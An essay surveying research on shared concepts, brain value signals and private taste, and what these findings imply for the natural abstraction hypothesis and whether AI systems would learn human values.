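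People who see colours differently, or not at all, can still share many of the associations other people have with them. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that most sighted people judge red to be heavier than yellow, and that early-blind people do too, but less strongly. *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness* reports that people with red-green colour blindness link colours to emotions almost exactly as others do, whether they see the colour or read its name. Yet the colour-blind participants in Kawakita and colleagues' experiment arranged colours differently from everyone else. So colour blindness can change how colours look relative to one another while leaving much of their meaning intact.

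### How many concepts of a finch?

Most words do not refer to anything as simple to compare as a coloured disc. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked how many different concepts people have for the same common noun. They recruited 1,799 people in the United States. Half answered questions about ten animals, including the finch, penguin and whale, and the other half answered questions about ten American politicians.

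Each person was assigned one target word, and about 90 people judged each word. They answered 36 questions, such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin, and then answered all of them again. They gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, so they were not clicking at random.

The researchers then let a program sort the people into clusters, with the number of clusters left open. The program weighs two considerations. One is simplicity. A person joins an existing cluster with a weight equal to the number of people already in it, or starts a new cluster with a weight of 1. The other is fit, since people in the same cluster should give the same answers, apart from a certain amount of noise. A parameter α sets the noise so that two answers from one cluster agree with probability

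1 − α / (2α + 1)

With α = 0.16 this is 0.88, the rate at which people agreed with themselves. For two people considered alone, each matching answer multiplies the odds that they share a concept by about 1.76, and each mismatch by about 0.24. They need to agree on at least 26 of the 36 questions before a single cluster becomes the better explanation.

In samples of up to 100 people, the program found between 5 and 13 versions of each animal concept and between 9 and 19 of each politician. To estimate how many versions the sample had missed, Marti and colleagues borrowed a formula that ecologists use to count unseen species. In its basic form, the number missed is about

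f₁² / 2f₂

where f₁ is the number of clusters with one member and f₂ the number with two. If four versions turned up once and two turned up twice, there are probably about four more. A refined form of the formula put the total at 6 to 50 versions per word.

The probability that two random people shared a version was only 14% to 70% for the animals, depending on the word, and 13% to 33% for the politicians, so the many versions were not just rare exceptions to one that nearly everybody held. People were also poor at judging how many others shared their view. On every question, they guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them. Their guesses stayed at around two thirds whether the true figure was near zero or near 80%, and rose only for the questions on which almost everyone agreed.

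Marti and colleagues report that reliability between people averaged 50%, ranging from 33% to 62%, and conclude that two random people are as likely to disagree as to agree. This statistic, which the clustering does not depend on, is hard to accept as it stands. If a share *p* of people choose one of two options, two random people match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never below one half, so the 33% figure must measure something else.

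A second experiment asked about features instead of comparisons. A thousand people answered 105 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a finch is smart, about each of two animals or two politicians. Their answers gave 6 to 11 versions for the animals and 6 to 16 for the politicians, close to the first result.

The count still assumes that people fall into distinct groups. If concepts of a finch varied smoothly through the population, the program would still divide them into clusters, and a larger or more reliable experiment would produce more clusters. Marti and colleagues expect that more questions would reveal more versions. This matters for the weaker natural abstraction hypothesis, which allows for several distinct abstractions but not a continuum of them. The experiment shows that people differ consistently, but it is weaker evidence that they fall into separate groups.

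### The same words in different languages

Marti and colleagues' participants all lived in one country. Bill Thompson, Seán Roberts and Gary Lupyan (2020) compared 1,010 meanings across 41 languages, using written text rather than judgements. They used a computer to estimate how closely words are related from the contexts they appear in. For each meaning, they then checked whether the most closely related words in one language were translations of those in another.

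Words for numbers, quantities and family relations aligned best. Words for natural kinds, such as animals and plants, aligned much less well, as did words for common actions and artefacts. Alignment was higher between languages whose speakers live near each other or have related histories or similar cultures.

This order fits poorly with the natural abstraction hypothesis, which implies that words for natural things should be among the easiest to translate. The method may partly explain the order. Number words are easy to align because their neighbours are mostly other number words, while a word for a plant also has neighbours from cooking, medicine and poetry. *Semantic similarity across languages reflects neurocognitive dimensions shaped by climate* gives the example of *rose*, which suggests romance in some languages but not in others. Speakers of two such languages would still point to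 the same flower. The study also links some of the variation to climate, and that part would be a response to different surroundings rather than a failure to converge in the same ones.

### Are these different abstractions?

Whether Marti and colleagues found different abstractions or different opinions depends on what an abstraction is for. If an abstraction is a summary that keeps what is useful for prediction, two people share it when they would expect the same things of a new example. Similarity judgements test this only indirectly. Someone who says a whale is more like a salmon than a seal may be thinking of its shape and habitat, while someone who says the opposite may be thinking of its biology. Both may know the same facts about whales but read the question differently. Each person would probably read it the same way both times, because the repeat came in the same session.

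The feature ratings show more clearly where people disagree. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they were divided on whether seals are graceful. People who disagree about this will still pick out the same animals on a beach and predict much the same behaviour. Marti and colleagues add that such people may differ only over the word "graceful". They also cite William Labov's experiments on cups and bowls, in which people disagreed more about odd shapes than about typical ones. People who differ in this way still agree on the typical members of a category and disagree about borderline cases.

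Some of the variation may still reflect real differences in concepts. Blind people who know that cherries are red but do not sort by colour would pass a simple test of shared knowledge, even though their concept works differently. *Avoiding Conflict* points out that matching answers do not guarantee matching concepts, because people can reach the same judgement from different underlying structures. To find out which differences matter, experimenters could ask people from different clusters to sort unfamiliar birds into finches and others, or to guess which other species would catch a disease found in finches. If people's clusters predicted their answers, Marti and colleagues would have found different abstractions in the full sense.

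Most conversations do not include such a test. Two people can talk about finches for years without meeting a case where their concepts would lead them to act differently. This may be why people readily assume that others share their meanings, and it also makes successful communication weak evidence that they do.

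## Value signals in different brains

Two people's brains could have a similar signal for how much something is worth, but that wouldn't be evidence that they value the same things. They may agree about which birds are finches, and their brains may compute a finch's worth from the same features, such as colour and song. They would still value the finch differently if one of them loves birdsong and the other can't stand it.

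### Choices between juices

In 2006, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC), a part of the frontal lobe just above the eyes, while monkeys chose between two juices offered in varying amounts. A monkey cannot say what a drop of grape juice is worth to it, so the experimenters inferred this from its choices. Suppose a monkey takes one drop of grape over one of apple, takes six drops of apple over one of grape, and picks each about half the time when the offer is one drop of grape or three of apple. One drop of grape is then worth three of apple. To estimate this number from many choices, experimenters can fit a curve such as

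P(apple) = 1 / ( 1 + exp[ −a ( log(q_apple / q_grape) − log ρ ) ] )

where each *q* is the number of drops on offer, ρ is the relative value of the juices (3 in the example), and *a* is larger the more consistently the monkey chooses.

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found three groups of neurons. *Offer value* cells tracked the value of one of the two offers, *chosen value* cells tracked the value of the offer the monkey picked, and *chosen juice* cells tracked which juice it picked. The table shows what each group would signal in the example, with values measured in drops of apple juice.

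| Offer | Usual choice | Offer value (grape) | Chosen value | Chosen juice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 grape or 1 apple | Grape | 3 | 3 | Grape |
| 1 grape or 6 apple | Apple | 3 | 6 | Apple |
| 2 grape or 3 apple | Grape | 6 | 6 | Grape |

Chosen value cells respond alike in the last two rows, although the monkey gets six drops of one juice in the first and two drops of another in the second. An offer value cell for grape, by contrast, could simply be following the number of drops of grape. Responses in the OFC also did not depend on whether a juice appeared on the left or the right, so they were not plans to move the eyes or a hand.

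A year later, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad reported that some neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex respond the same way to an option whatever the alternative is. Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007) connects this with transitivity, the rule that anyone who prefers lobster to steak and steak to salmon should prefer lobster to salmon. The drink whose value a neuron signals can change, however. According to WashU Medicine, neurons that had signalled the value of grape juice later signalled the value of kiwi punch when the monkey had a new pair of drinks to choose from.

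Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, gave mice the same kind of choice and found groups of neurons that encoded the values of the options, the choice and the chosen value, as in monkeys. But the mouse neurons encoded the value of whatever was offered at a particular place, whereas monkey neurons encode the value of a particular juice. The two species seem to have the same signal but organize it differently. They could easily have inherited it from a common ancestor, since both have an orbitofrontal cortex.

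### One scale for food and money in people

For people, the main question has been whether the brain values very different things on one scale. In 2009, Vikram Chib and colleagues scanned people while they made real decisions about buying food, other goods and monetary gambles. The abstract, which Bownds (2009) quotes in *Where our brain computes value*, reports that activity in a single area of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) tracked how much a person valued all three. The vmPFC is in the lower middle of the frontal lobes and overlaps with the inner part of the OFC.

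An area could respond to both food and money without putting them on the same scale. On a common scale, a snack and two dollars would produce the same response in someone who is indifferent between them. *Comparing Apples and Oranges* (Levy and Glimcher, 2011) tested for such a scale with hungry and thirsty volunteers who made risky choices for money, food and water. Parts of both the vmPFC and the striatum, a structure deep in the brain involved in learning from rewards, responded to the value of money and of food, but only the vmPFC significantly represented the two on a common scale. *The root of all value* (Levy and Glimcher, 2012) combined the results of many experiments and again identified a part of the vmPFC as the main area with such a scale. Other research, summarized in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, found that activity in the rear part of the vmPFC follows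 each person's own exchange rate between money and looking at attractive faces.

fMRI cannot establish that the same neurons value the snack and the money, because a voxel could contain some neurons for each. Shuster and Levy (2018), in *Common Sense in Choice*, got a little closer by presenting lotteries either on a screen or through headphones. A program trained on brain patterns from lotteries that people had seen could decode the value of lotteries they had heard, and the reverse. This shows that part of the value code doesn't depend on the sense that delivers the offer, but both kinds of trial involved lotteries, so it says less about dissimilar rewards.

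There is also a theoretical reason to expect a common scale in any brain that makes many kinds of choice. An animal that stored a separate exchange rate for every pair of goods would need 190 rates for 20 goods, and would have to revise 19 of them whenever one food turned out to be less nourishing than it had seemed. With a common scale, it would need 20 values and would have to revise only one. Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, calls this kind of reasoning the "How else?" argument. It explains why very different learners might all develop a common scale, but it doesn't constrain where any of them places a given thing on that scale.

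### Does the brain hold values at all?

In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) argue that the brain may not use a common scale of value for most choices. By value they mean a single number that describes an option itself, not just its rank among the alternatives, and that can be compared across all kinds of goods. They accept that the brain can compute such numbers when it has to. But someone choosing between an orange and a car doesn't need to compute them, because the right choice depends on whether the person is thirsty or has somewhere to go.

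Much of Hayden and Niv's case concerns what the recordings measure. Experimenters infer value from choices, so anything that influences choices, including attention, arousal and the vigour of a movement, will be correlated with value. Many neurons in the OFC have no relationship with value, and some fire less as value rises. If a task uses only three juices and the neurons simply encode which juice is which, a few will by chance fire most for the best juice and least for the worst. In a 1999 experiment by Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz, neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. Hayden and Niv think this looks more like the result of a comparison than like the values being compared.

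They also point out that an animal can learn to choose well without learning what its options are worth. In *actor-critic* learning, a critic estimates how much reward to expect in the current situation, and an actor becomes more likely to repeat actions that turn out better than expected. Suppose four actions yield one, two, three and three drops of juice. The actor may end up with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It always gets three drops, but its weights no longer show that the second action is better than the first, or that the fourth is as good as the third.

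A 2015 experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues suggests that people sometimes learn which option to pick rather than what each option is worth. Participants learned which of two options won more often, and which of two other options lost less often. When they later had to choose between the worse of the winning options and the better of the losing ones, they tended to choose the losing option, which had been the better pick in its original pair. If they had learned values, they should have chosen the winning option, since an option that sometimes wins is worth more than one that sometimes loses.

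Hayden and Niv's most distant example is a swarm of honeybees looking for a new home. Possible sites differ in about 20 ways that matter, but each scout samples only three or four of these, and poorly. The scouts then compete to recruit others to their site until one site wins. The swarm can usually choose without any bee knowing a site's overall value, which shows that the pressure to make good choices does not force every system to have a common scale.

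Experiments that change the neurons' activity provide the strongest reply to the objection about correlation. In 2020, Sébastien Ballesta and colleagues electrically stimulated the OFC of monkeys choosing between juices. Offer value cells for different juices are intermixed, so an electrode cannot stimulate the cells for just one juice. The researchers instead made use of how these cells adapt to the values on offer. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* reports that the cells' firing rate rises linearly with value, with a slope inversely proportional to the range of values in the current session. Suppose that grape offers range from 0 to 10 units of value, apple offers range from 0 to 5, and each cell's firing rate varies by 10 spikes per second across its range. One extra spike per second then adds the equivalent of one unit of value to grape but only half a unit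 to apple. Weak stimulation of all the cells should therefore shift choices towards grape.

*Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* (Washington University in St. Louis) reported that weak current in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) shifted monkeys' choices towards the juice with the larger range. Strong current made choices more variable and, when applied during one of two successive offers, shifted them towards the other offer. A shift that depends on the range is hard to explain if the cells encode only the identity of the juice. In the published *Peer Review File* (2020), one referee suggested that monkeys confused by the current might fall back on the juice they had chosen more often, which could also be the one with the larger range. Another doubted that the monkeys compared the two values in the OFC. Ballesta and colleagues answered that they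 did not claim to settle that question. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* later reported that weak stimulation could disrupt the comparison without changing the values of the offers.

Adaptation also weakens the argument from Tremblay and Schultz's results. A cell can respond differently to the same juice in different sessions because it has adjusted its responses to a different range of values. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* found that changing the range did not change the monkeys' preferences, so later stages of the circuit must correct for this adjustment.

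Sripada replies to the argument about actor-critic learning that the common scale is still there, but earlier, during learning. An actor can improve only if it gets a signal of how good an action's results were overall, and for an animal that needs food, water and safety, that signal has to add them up. This is a persuasive defence of the general idea, but it gives up the claim that the OFC experiments were meant to support, that the brain compares values at the moment of choice. Some research on rats fits the weaker claim. Miller, Botvinick and colleagues (2022) state their conclusion in their title, *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*, and *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* found that rats kept choosing normally when researchers silenced the inner part of the OFC. But Kuwabara and colleagues severely disrupted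 the choices of mice by silencing the outer part. The species, tasks and parts of the OFC all differ, so it is unclear whether these results conflict.

Hayden and Niv propose a much more decisive test. If neurons encode value on a true scale, two pictures that each promise 0.1 ml of juice should together produce the same response as one picture that promises 0.2 ml, even when the monkey has never seen the two together. To their knowledge, nobody had run this test.

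### Predicting how one person feels from other people's brains

If people share a value signal, a program trained on some people's brain activity should be able to tell from another person's brain activity whether that person finds something pleasant or unpleasant. In *Population coding of affect across stimuli, modalities and individuals*, Chikazoe, Lee and colleagues (2014) scanned the brains of 16 people as they viewed 128 pictures of complex scenes. After each picture, participants rated how positive and how negative it made them feel.

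Average activity in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) was a poor guide to whether a person found a scene pleasant or unpleasant, because activity rose with both positive and negative ratings in about three quarters of the OFC tissue that responded to feelings. Patterns across voxels were more informative. Using representational similarity analysis, Chikazoe and colleagues found that patterns in early visual cortex reflected simple visual features best, patterns in ventral temporal cortex reflected whether the scene contained something animate, and patterns in the OFC reflected how pleasant the person found it. These three properties were almost uncorrelated in the pictures, so the OFC result was not a by-product of the other two.

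The participants also tasted pleasant and unpleasant liquids. Ventral temporal cortex had a vision-specific code for pleasantness, and the anterior insula, a fold of cortex that processes taste, had a taste-specific one. The OFC had a code that covered both. It was also the only region where other people's patterns could be used to classify how someone felt. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Core Affect in Individuals from fMRI Responses*, also classified feelings across people, using five-second video clips, although they had only 11 participants.

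In a larger experiment in 2015, Luke Chang and colleagues trained a program on the brain activity of 121 people looking at neutral and disturbing photographs, then tested it on 61 others. It could distinguish a person's response to the photographs they found most upsetting from their response to the least upsetting ones 93.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It didn't respond to physical pain, so it was not simply detecting intense experiences.

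This accuracy is for the easiest comparison, between the two ends of the scale. It reflects both a shared brain signal and similar reactions to the pictures. Nearly everyone finds a photograph of a mutilated body more upsetting than one of a chair, so a program given only each photograph's average rating would also do well. A better test would use pictures that some people love and others hate. If a program trained on the brain activity of people who love a picture could detect from a new person's brain activity that they hate it, it would have found a signal that people share even when they feel differently about the picture.

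Researchers also disagree about where the common code is. *Cross-modal representations of first-hand and vicarious pain, disgust and fairness* compared several kinds of unpleasant experience and found shared patterns in the anterior insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, which is higher on the inner surface of the frontal lobe. In the OFC, the patterns were specific to each kind, the opposite of what Chikazoe and colleagues found.

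### Shared features with personal weights

A brain has to get the value of a new painting from somewhere. In 2021, Kiyohito Iigaya and colleagues proposed that it adds up the painting's features, each multiplied by a personal weight:

liking of person *p* for painting *i* = c_p + Σ_k w_pk × f_ik

Here f_ik is how much of feature *k* the painting has, w_pk is how much person *p* likes or dislikes that feature, and c_p is how generous the person's ratings are overall. Some features were low-level, such as brightness and contrast. Others were high-level, such as how abstract the painting was or how much movement it seemed to contain. Two people who agree about a painting's features can still rate it differently because they weight those features differently. If a painting scores 2 for contrast and 1 for abstractness, these features add 1 to the rating of someone with weights of 1 and −1, and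 subtract 1 from the rating of someone with weights of −1 and 1.

Iigaya and colleagues collected ratings from more than a thousand people online and from a few people in the laboratory, who each rated a very large number of paintings. When they fitted the formula's weights to each laboratory participant, it predicted how much that person would like paintings left out of the fitting, well above chance but far from perfectly. Weights fitted to one group of people also predicted other people's ratings to some extent, so the weights are partly shared. The researchers also trained an image-recognition network to predict liking without giving it their chosen features. Its later layers contained more information about the high-level features.

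In 2023, Iigaya and colleagues scanned six people as they each rated about a thousand paintings. Early visual areas represented low-level features, later visual areas represented high-level features, and parietal and lateral prefrontal cortex represented both. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex followed how much the person liked the painting overall. This roughly matches other brain evidence that people largely share visual features and have a common region for value. Differences in taste would then lie in the weights that connect the features to value. However, the same weighting model would also fit if people learned their preferences from particular paintings and the features only happened to correlate with those preferences.

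Simple visual features can predict preferences even in people who have learned nothing about art. *Chromatic and spatial image statistics predict infants’ visual preferences* found that statistics of colour and detail predict both which artworks infants look at and which ones adults like. But how much a feature matters can depend on the kind of image and on the viewer. *Item Features Interact With Item Category in Their Influence on Preferences* reports that people preferred more saturated colours in faces but not in snacks or computer-generated patterns. In *Beauty in abstract paintings*, different clusters of viewers liked different low-level features. *Aesthetic experience models human learning* cites a study in which some people responded most to art that inspired awe and others to art that inspired fear, so the features may need to include a person's own reactions.

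### How much taste do people share?

In 2006, Johannes Hönekopp introduced a way to measure how much of taste is private. People rate the same set of faces twice. Some of the variation in the ratings comes from faces that everyone finds more attractive than others, which is shared taste. Some comes from individuals who consistently rate particular faces higher or lower than the group does, which is private taste. The second round of ratings separates these lasting preferences from passing moods and carelessness. In its simplest form,

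private share = V_private / ( V_private + V_shared )

where each *V* is the variance of one component. For the attractiveness of faces, Hönekopp found that private and shared taste were about equally important.

Helmut Leder and colleagues used the same approach for art in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*. They asked 95 women to rate 100 faces and 100 abstract artworks. Private taste accounted for about 40% of the consistent variation for faces and 75% for artworks. In 2018, Edward Vessel and colleagues compared more kinds of pictures and found that people agreed most about faces and natural landscapes and less about buildings and works of art.

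Evolution may not fully explain why people share tastes in natural things, because they don't always agree about them. The human voice is as natural as the face, but *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* used recordings of 22 classical singers performing and speaking in five styles and found that listeners' tastes differed greatly. Vessel and Nava Rubin had earlier proposed that people like things to a similar degree when those things mean much the same to them, an explanation summarized in *Taxonomy of Individual Variations in Aesthetic Responses to Fractal Patterns*. A picture of a beach has a similar meaning for most people, whereas an abstract image reminds each viewer of something different.

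Twin studies can help separate the effects of genes and environment because identical twins share more of their genes than fraternal twins do. In 2015, Laura Germine and colleagues found that individual differences in face preferences came mostly from people's personal environments rather than their genes. For abstract images, *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared* found no genetic influence on how typical a person's taste was, but did find an influence from the environment family members share. Private taste therefore appears to depend heavily on experience, which makes it a poor candidate for something all brains would learn, even among people with nearly the same eyes and visual cortex.

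The percentages depend on which pictures the researchers choose, so we can't say that people share exactly 60% of their taste in faces. Suppose that the shared and private variances for a set of faces are both 1, so the private share is 50%. If the researchers add some extremely attractive and extremely unattractive faces, the shared variance might rise to 3 while the private variance stays at 1, and the private share would fall to 25%. Comparing the percentages for faces and art is therefore risky unless both sets of pictures cover a similar range of quality.

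### One story, two interpretations

People can also see and hear the same events but disagree about what they mean. In 2017, Yaara Yeshurun and colleagues scanned people listening to a version of a J. D. Salinger story. In it, a husband phones a friend late at night to ask where his wife is, while a woman lies beside the friend. Before playing everyone the same recording, the researchers told one group that the wife was having an affair with the friend, and told the other that she was faithful and the husband paranoid.

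Early auditory cortex responded to the sounds similarly in both groups. In language areas and the *default mode network*, a set of regions along the midline and sides of the brain that helps people follow a story over minutes, responses were more similar between people who shared an interpretation than between people who didn't. The groups' responses also differed most when their interpretations did. Because the researchers assigned the interpretations, they could be confident that the interpretation caused the difference.

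*Neural representations of naturalistic events are updated* reports a similar experiment using a film in which a doctor turns out to be a ghost. Some viewers knew this from the start, some found out at the end, and some never did. While people watched, activity patterns in parts of the default mode network were more similar among viewers who shared an interpretation. When people described the film afterwards, the patterns of those who had learned the twist at the end resembled those of viewers who had always known it, although the two groups had interpreted the film differently while watching. Activity in these regions therefore depends on more than the film's pictures and sounds.

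Political views let researchers study differences in interpretation that they did not assign. In 2020, Yuan Chang Leong and colleagues scanned 38 Americans with liberal or conservative views on immigration while they watched news clips, campaign advertisements and speeches about it. Activity in visual and auditory areas followed the videos in the same way in both groups, but responses differed in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, an area high on the inner surface of the frontal lobe that is involved in interpreting other people's intentions. This difference was larger when speakers used moral and emotional language or mentioned risks. People whose activity in this area was closer to the average for one group were more likely to move towards that group's position after watching.

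The divergence is small compared with what people share. Suppose the shared response to a video accounts for 10% of the variation in a region's activity, and the response shared only by people with the same interpretation accounts for another 2%. Inter-subject correlation would then be 0.12 between people who agree and 0.10 between people who disagree. That difference would be statistically detectable with enough pairs of people, but too small to infer one person's politics reliably. *Context modulates brain state dynamics and behavioral responses during narrative comprehension*, a 2026 study of listeners who heard the same story with different introductions, describes its effects as modest and typical of fMRI with natural stimuli. Most of the brain states it identified appeared in both groups.

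The line between shared senses and divergent interpretation is also not always clear. *The paradoxical brain* cites political studies that found differences between liberals and conservatives in early sensory areas too. The two groups may have looked at different parts of the screen, like the cartoon viewers in Borovska and de Haas's experiment, rather than seen the same things differently. Interpretations also don't always fall into two camps. In *Inferior parietal lobule and early visual areas support elicitation of individualized meanings*, listeners reported what one story brought to mind, and the differences between pairs of listeners formed a smooth continuum. If these were differences in abstractions rather than in passing associations, they would count against even the weaker version of the natural abstraction hypothesis.

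These story experiments didn't measure how much people valued anything, but a 2023 study by Daantje de Bruin and colleagues came closer. They scanned 44 liberals and conservatives who read single words, including political ones such as "immigration" and "abortion", and then watched political videos. People with the same ideology responded more similarly to the political words, were more synchronized during the videos, and divided the videos into scenes at more similar points. Pairs of people with more similar responses to the words in the striatum and amygdala, which respond to rewards and threats, were also more synchronized during the more inflammatory videos. De Bruin and colleagues think that polarized viewing may begin with the different feelings people attach to political concepts. The data fit that explanation, but liberals and conservatives also follow different news and talk to different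 people, and either difference could affect responses to both the words and the videos. Assigning people a new opinion on an unfamiliar issue, as Yeshurun and colleagues did with the faithful wife, would show whether the feelings come first.

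## Whether agreement in perception carries over to values

Liberals and conservatives can watch the same video about immigration, see the same people and hear the same words, and still want opposite things to happen. Even so, some alignment researchers hope that observers who share abstractions in perception will have something in common when it comes to values too. Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

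1. Different observers form the same abstractions from what they sense.
2. They do this because an observer with a bad summary of the world makes bad predictions, and learning replaces that summary with a better one.
3. The same process extends to values.
4. A capable learner will therefore form human values as a concept.

The third premise has two possible meanings. It could mean that learning corrects an observer's beliefs about what people value, just as it corrects beliefs about where edges are. The conclusion can still follow in that case, but the observer might not care about human values at all. The premise could also mean that learning corrects both these beliefs and what the observer itself wants. Different observers should then end up wanting the same things, which is a much stronger claim.

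### Where shared perception comes from

Brain recordings support the first premise better for simple visual features than for abstract concepts such as fairness or loyalty. People in the same country differ even in what they think a finch is like.

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* disagrees with the natural abstraction hypothesis mainly about the second premise. The essay accepts that observers converge, but treats this as a fact about learners under similar pressures, which isn't automatically evidence that the abstraction belongs to the world. This matters for values because an AI system lacks many of the pressures that shaped people, such as having to raise children or depend on neighbours for food.

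Several replies to the essay question this distinction. One argues that the relevant pressures are close to universal, since every learner needs to predict well without wasting time or memory. Another holds that the difference lies in how observers measure similarity. Colours that cluster tightly when described by their red, green and blue components often don't when described by hue, saturation and lightness. Natural clusters would therefore require a natural way of measuring similarity.

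A third participant answered that information theory avoids having to choose such a measure. The other side doubted that anyone had established this, and argued that without clusters there would be no concepts. The third participant then gave the example of a scatter of dots that come from two sources. A smooth, reversible warp spreads the dots out until no clusters remain, but it loses no information about which source each dot came from:

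I(g(X); Z) = I(X; Z)

Here *X* is a dot's original position, *Z* is its source, *g* is the warp and *I* is mutual information. The shortest description of the dots still includes two sources, so an observer can recover the concept without seeing clusters. The equation guarantees that the warp preserves the information about a dot's source, but not that every learner will look for it. For values, *Z* would have to be something like whether an act is good, and people in a moral dispute often disagree about what that variable is.

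### What corrects a want?

A simple learning rule shows how perception and values differ:

new estimate = old estimate + η × (outcome − old estimate)

where η sets the speed of learning. When an observer predicts how bright a spot will be, the outcome is the light that arrives, which is the same for anyone standing in that place. When an animal estimates how rewarding a food will be, the outcome is the animal's own reward.

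Suppose a mouse and a cat both start by estimating the reward from sugar at 0.5, with a learning rate η of 0.2. The mouse gets a reward of 1, and the cat, which can't taste sweetness, gets 0. After one taste their estimates are 0.6 and 0.4, and after many they are close to 1 and 0. Both animals then predict their own reward with almost no error, yet they value sugar very differently. They could still learn the same things about the shape and weight of a sugar cube.

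The main disanalogy in the argument is that perceptions and desires are not corrected in the same way. Someone who misjudges where the edge of a table is will eventually miss the table when putting down a cup. But someone with an unusual desire can have a perfect model of the world and never come across a fact that shows the desire to be wrong. Philosophers call this a difference in *direction of fit*, and Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated it with a shopper's list and a detective's record of what the shopper buys. The detective corrects the record if it doesn't match the basket, whereas the shopper changes what is in the basket if it doesn't match the list.

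Kaj Sotala, a researcher who wanted to clarify what AI systems should learn, defines human values as mental representations that encode the brain's value function (roughly, its estimate of future reward) by carrying an emotional colouring that depends on context. Under this definition, two people could share a representation of dogs while one person's carries fear and the other's affection.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, expects a similar boundary inside AI systems. He wouldn't be surprised to find a recognizable concept of electrons in one, but he expects much larger differences in concepts that involve the system itself. An AI might have no notion of "easy to understand", because easiness is not a property of the environment.

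Still, some outside influences do correct wants. Someone who wants a medicine because they believe it cures headaches will probably stop wanting it when it fails, but this only corrects their belief about how to relieve pain and doesn't change their wish to be free of it. Natural selection removes animals that don't want to eat, but it favours whatever helps each species reproduce. Other people correct wants through praise and punishment, mostly pushing them towards the customs of their own community.

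### What people care about, and how much

Wentworth, who proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, separates human values from their *inputs*, the things that people care about. In a comment on McDougall's December 2021 review, he said he had put the probability that the hypothesis is true and the inputs to human values are natural abstractions at about 70%, and had since raised it to at least 85%. The review had attached the 70% to a different claim, that a broad class of predictive systems would end up with a simple representation of human values. Wentworth was less certain whether human values are themselves a natural abstraction, and said the main kind of argument against this was the wide differences between cultures. In another discussion he called himself agnostic on that question.

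In the 2022 AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth gives his pants, windows and trees as examples of things he cares about, as opposed to fluctuations in quantum fields. A good theory of abstraction would therefore greatly narrow the search for human values, since researchers could ignore every preference that makes sense only at the level of particles.

The search would still be far from over, because people also weigh the same things differently, as they do the features of a painting. Suppose one policy scores 3 for liberty and 1 for security, another scores 1 and 4, and people multiply each score by its weight and add the results. Someone who gives liberty a weight of 2 and security a weight of 1 values the policies at 7 and 6, and prefers the first. Someone with the opposite weights values them at 5 and 9, and prefers the second, even though the two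 people agree on every score. With 20 inputs and ten possible weights for each, there are 10²⁰ sets of weights, so most of the question would remain open even with a complete list of what people care about.

AISafety.info's *What is the natural abstractions hypothesis?* is more hopeful. It suggests that even if values aren't natural abstractions, natural inputs could limit the form values take and make them easier to find. In some kinds of training, this might be enough for a system to find a good approximation of them by default.

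McDougall suggested in reply to Wentworth that cultural disagreement might even support the hypothesis. People argue about why liberty matters and what they should give up for it, but they could hardly do so without some shared concept of liberty. This is a good point about the concepts that values use as inputs. McDougall also cautioned that influences such as European imperialism have shaped every culture and that human minds are very alike compared with the range of possible minds, so cultures, like mammals, are not independent cases.

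A commenter on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth's introduction to his research project, raises a different doubt. In most sciences, a few numbers are enough to make a useful prediction, such as how fast a sled will go, but the commenter regards the social sciences as an exception. Human values seem closer to the subject matter of the social sciences than to that of physics.

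### Is "good" a natural abstraction?

Wentworth suspects that niceness and cooperation are more likely to be natural abstractions than human values as a whole are, though he isn't very confident. He accepts that the human versions of both may be specific to an environment made up mainly of human minds.

Readers of *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* disagreed about this. One argued that human moral instincts are adaptations to life as an intelligent social primate that cooperates in large groups of mostly unrelated individuals. On this view, different human cultures should converge on something like "good", but intelligent insects with a colony's social structure might not. Another guessed that different kinds of agent will not reliably converge on "good" as humans know it, but allowed that it might be a natural abstraction for a learner trying to predict humans.

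Davidad, who directs a programme on AI safeguards at the British research funding agency ARIA, is much more optimistic. In *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* (2026), he tells Gabriel Alfour that language models seem to have grasped what it means to be good, rather than merely mirroring human values, at some point between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. He thinks the most efficient way for a system to become strategically capable is to learn nearly all human concepts, including moral ones, and make them more coherent. *Ivan Vendrov's Shortform* describes this as a strong change of mind by someone who understands the risks of AI unusually well. Davidad now expects such systems to become better still as they improve themselves.

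Davidad told Vals, in *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, that independent minds would come to agree on principles such as compassion, non-coercion and the relief of suffering. He doesn't expect them all to agree on one person, one vote, because it is hard to define an individual in general. He believes that minds across many universes choose which other minds to simulate, and that ethical ways of living are those the largest coalition of these minds would favour. If he is right, there is an outside standard for wants after all. But nobody can observe the coalition, so a mind would have to work out the standard by reasoning, without the steady correction it gets from its senses.

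Davidad also concedes that AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games by playing against itself, is a compelling example of how to build an amoral optimizer. He considers it crucial that today's leading models take in human literature before they start to optimize for goals. His case therefore doesn't imply that any capable learner will find the good. A model that picks up moral concepts from human writing is more like a blind person who learns from conversation that red is closer to orange than to green. Both learned the structure from other people, so neither provides independent evidence for it.

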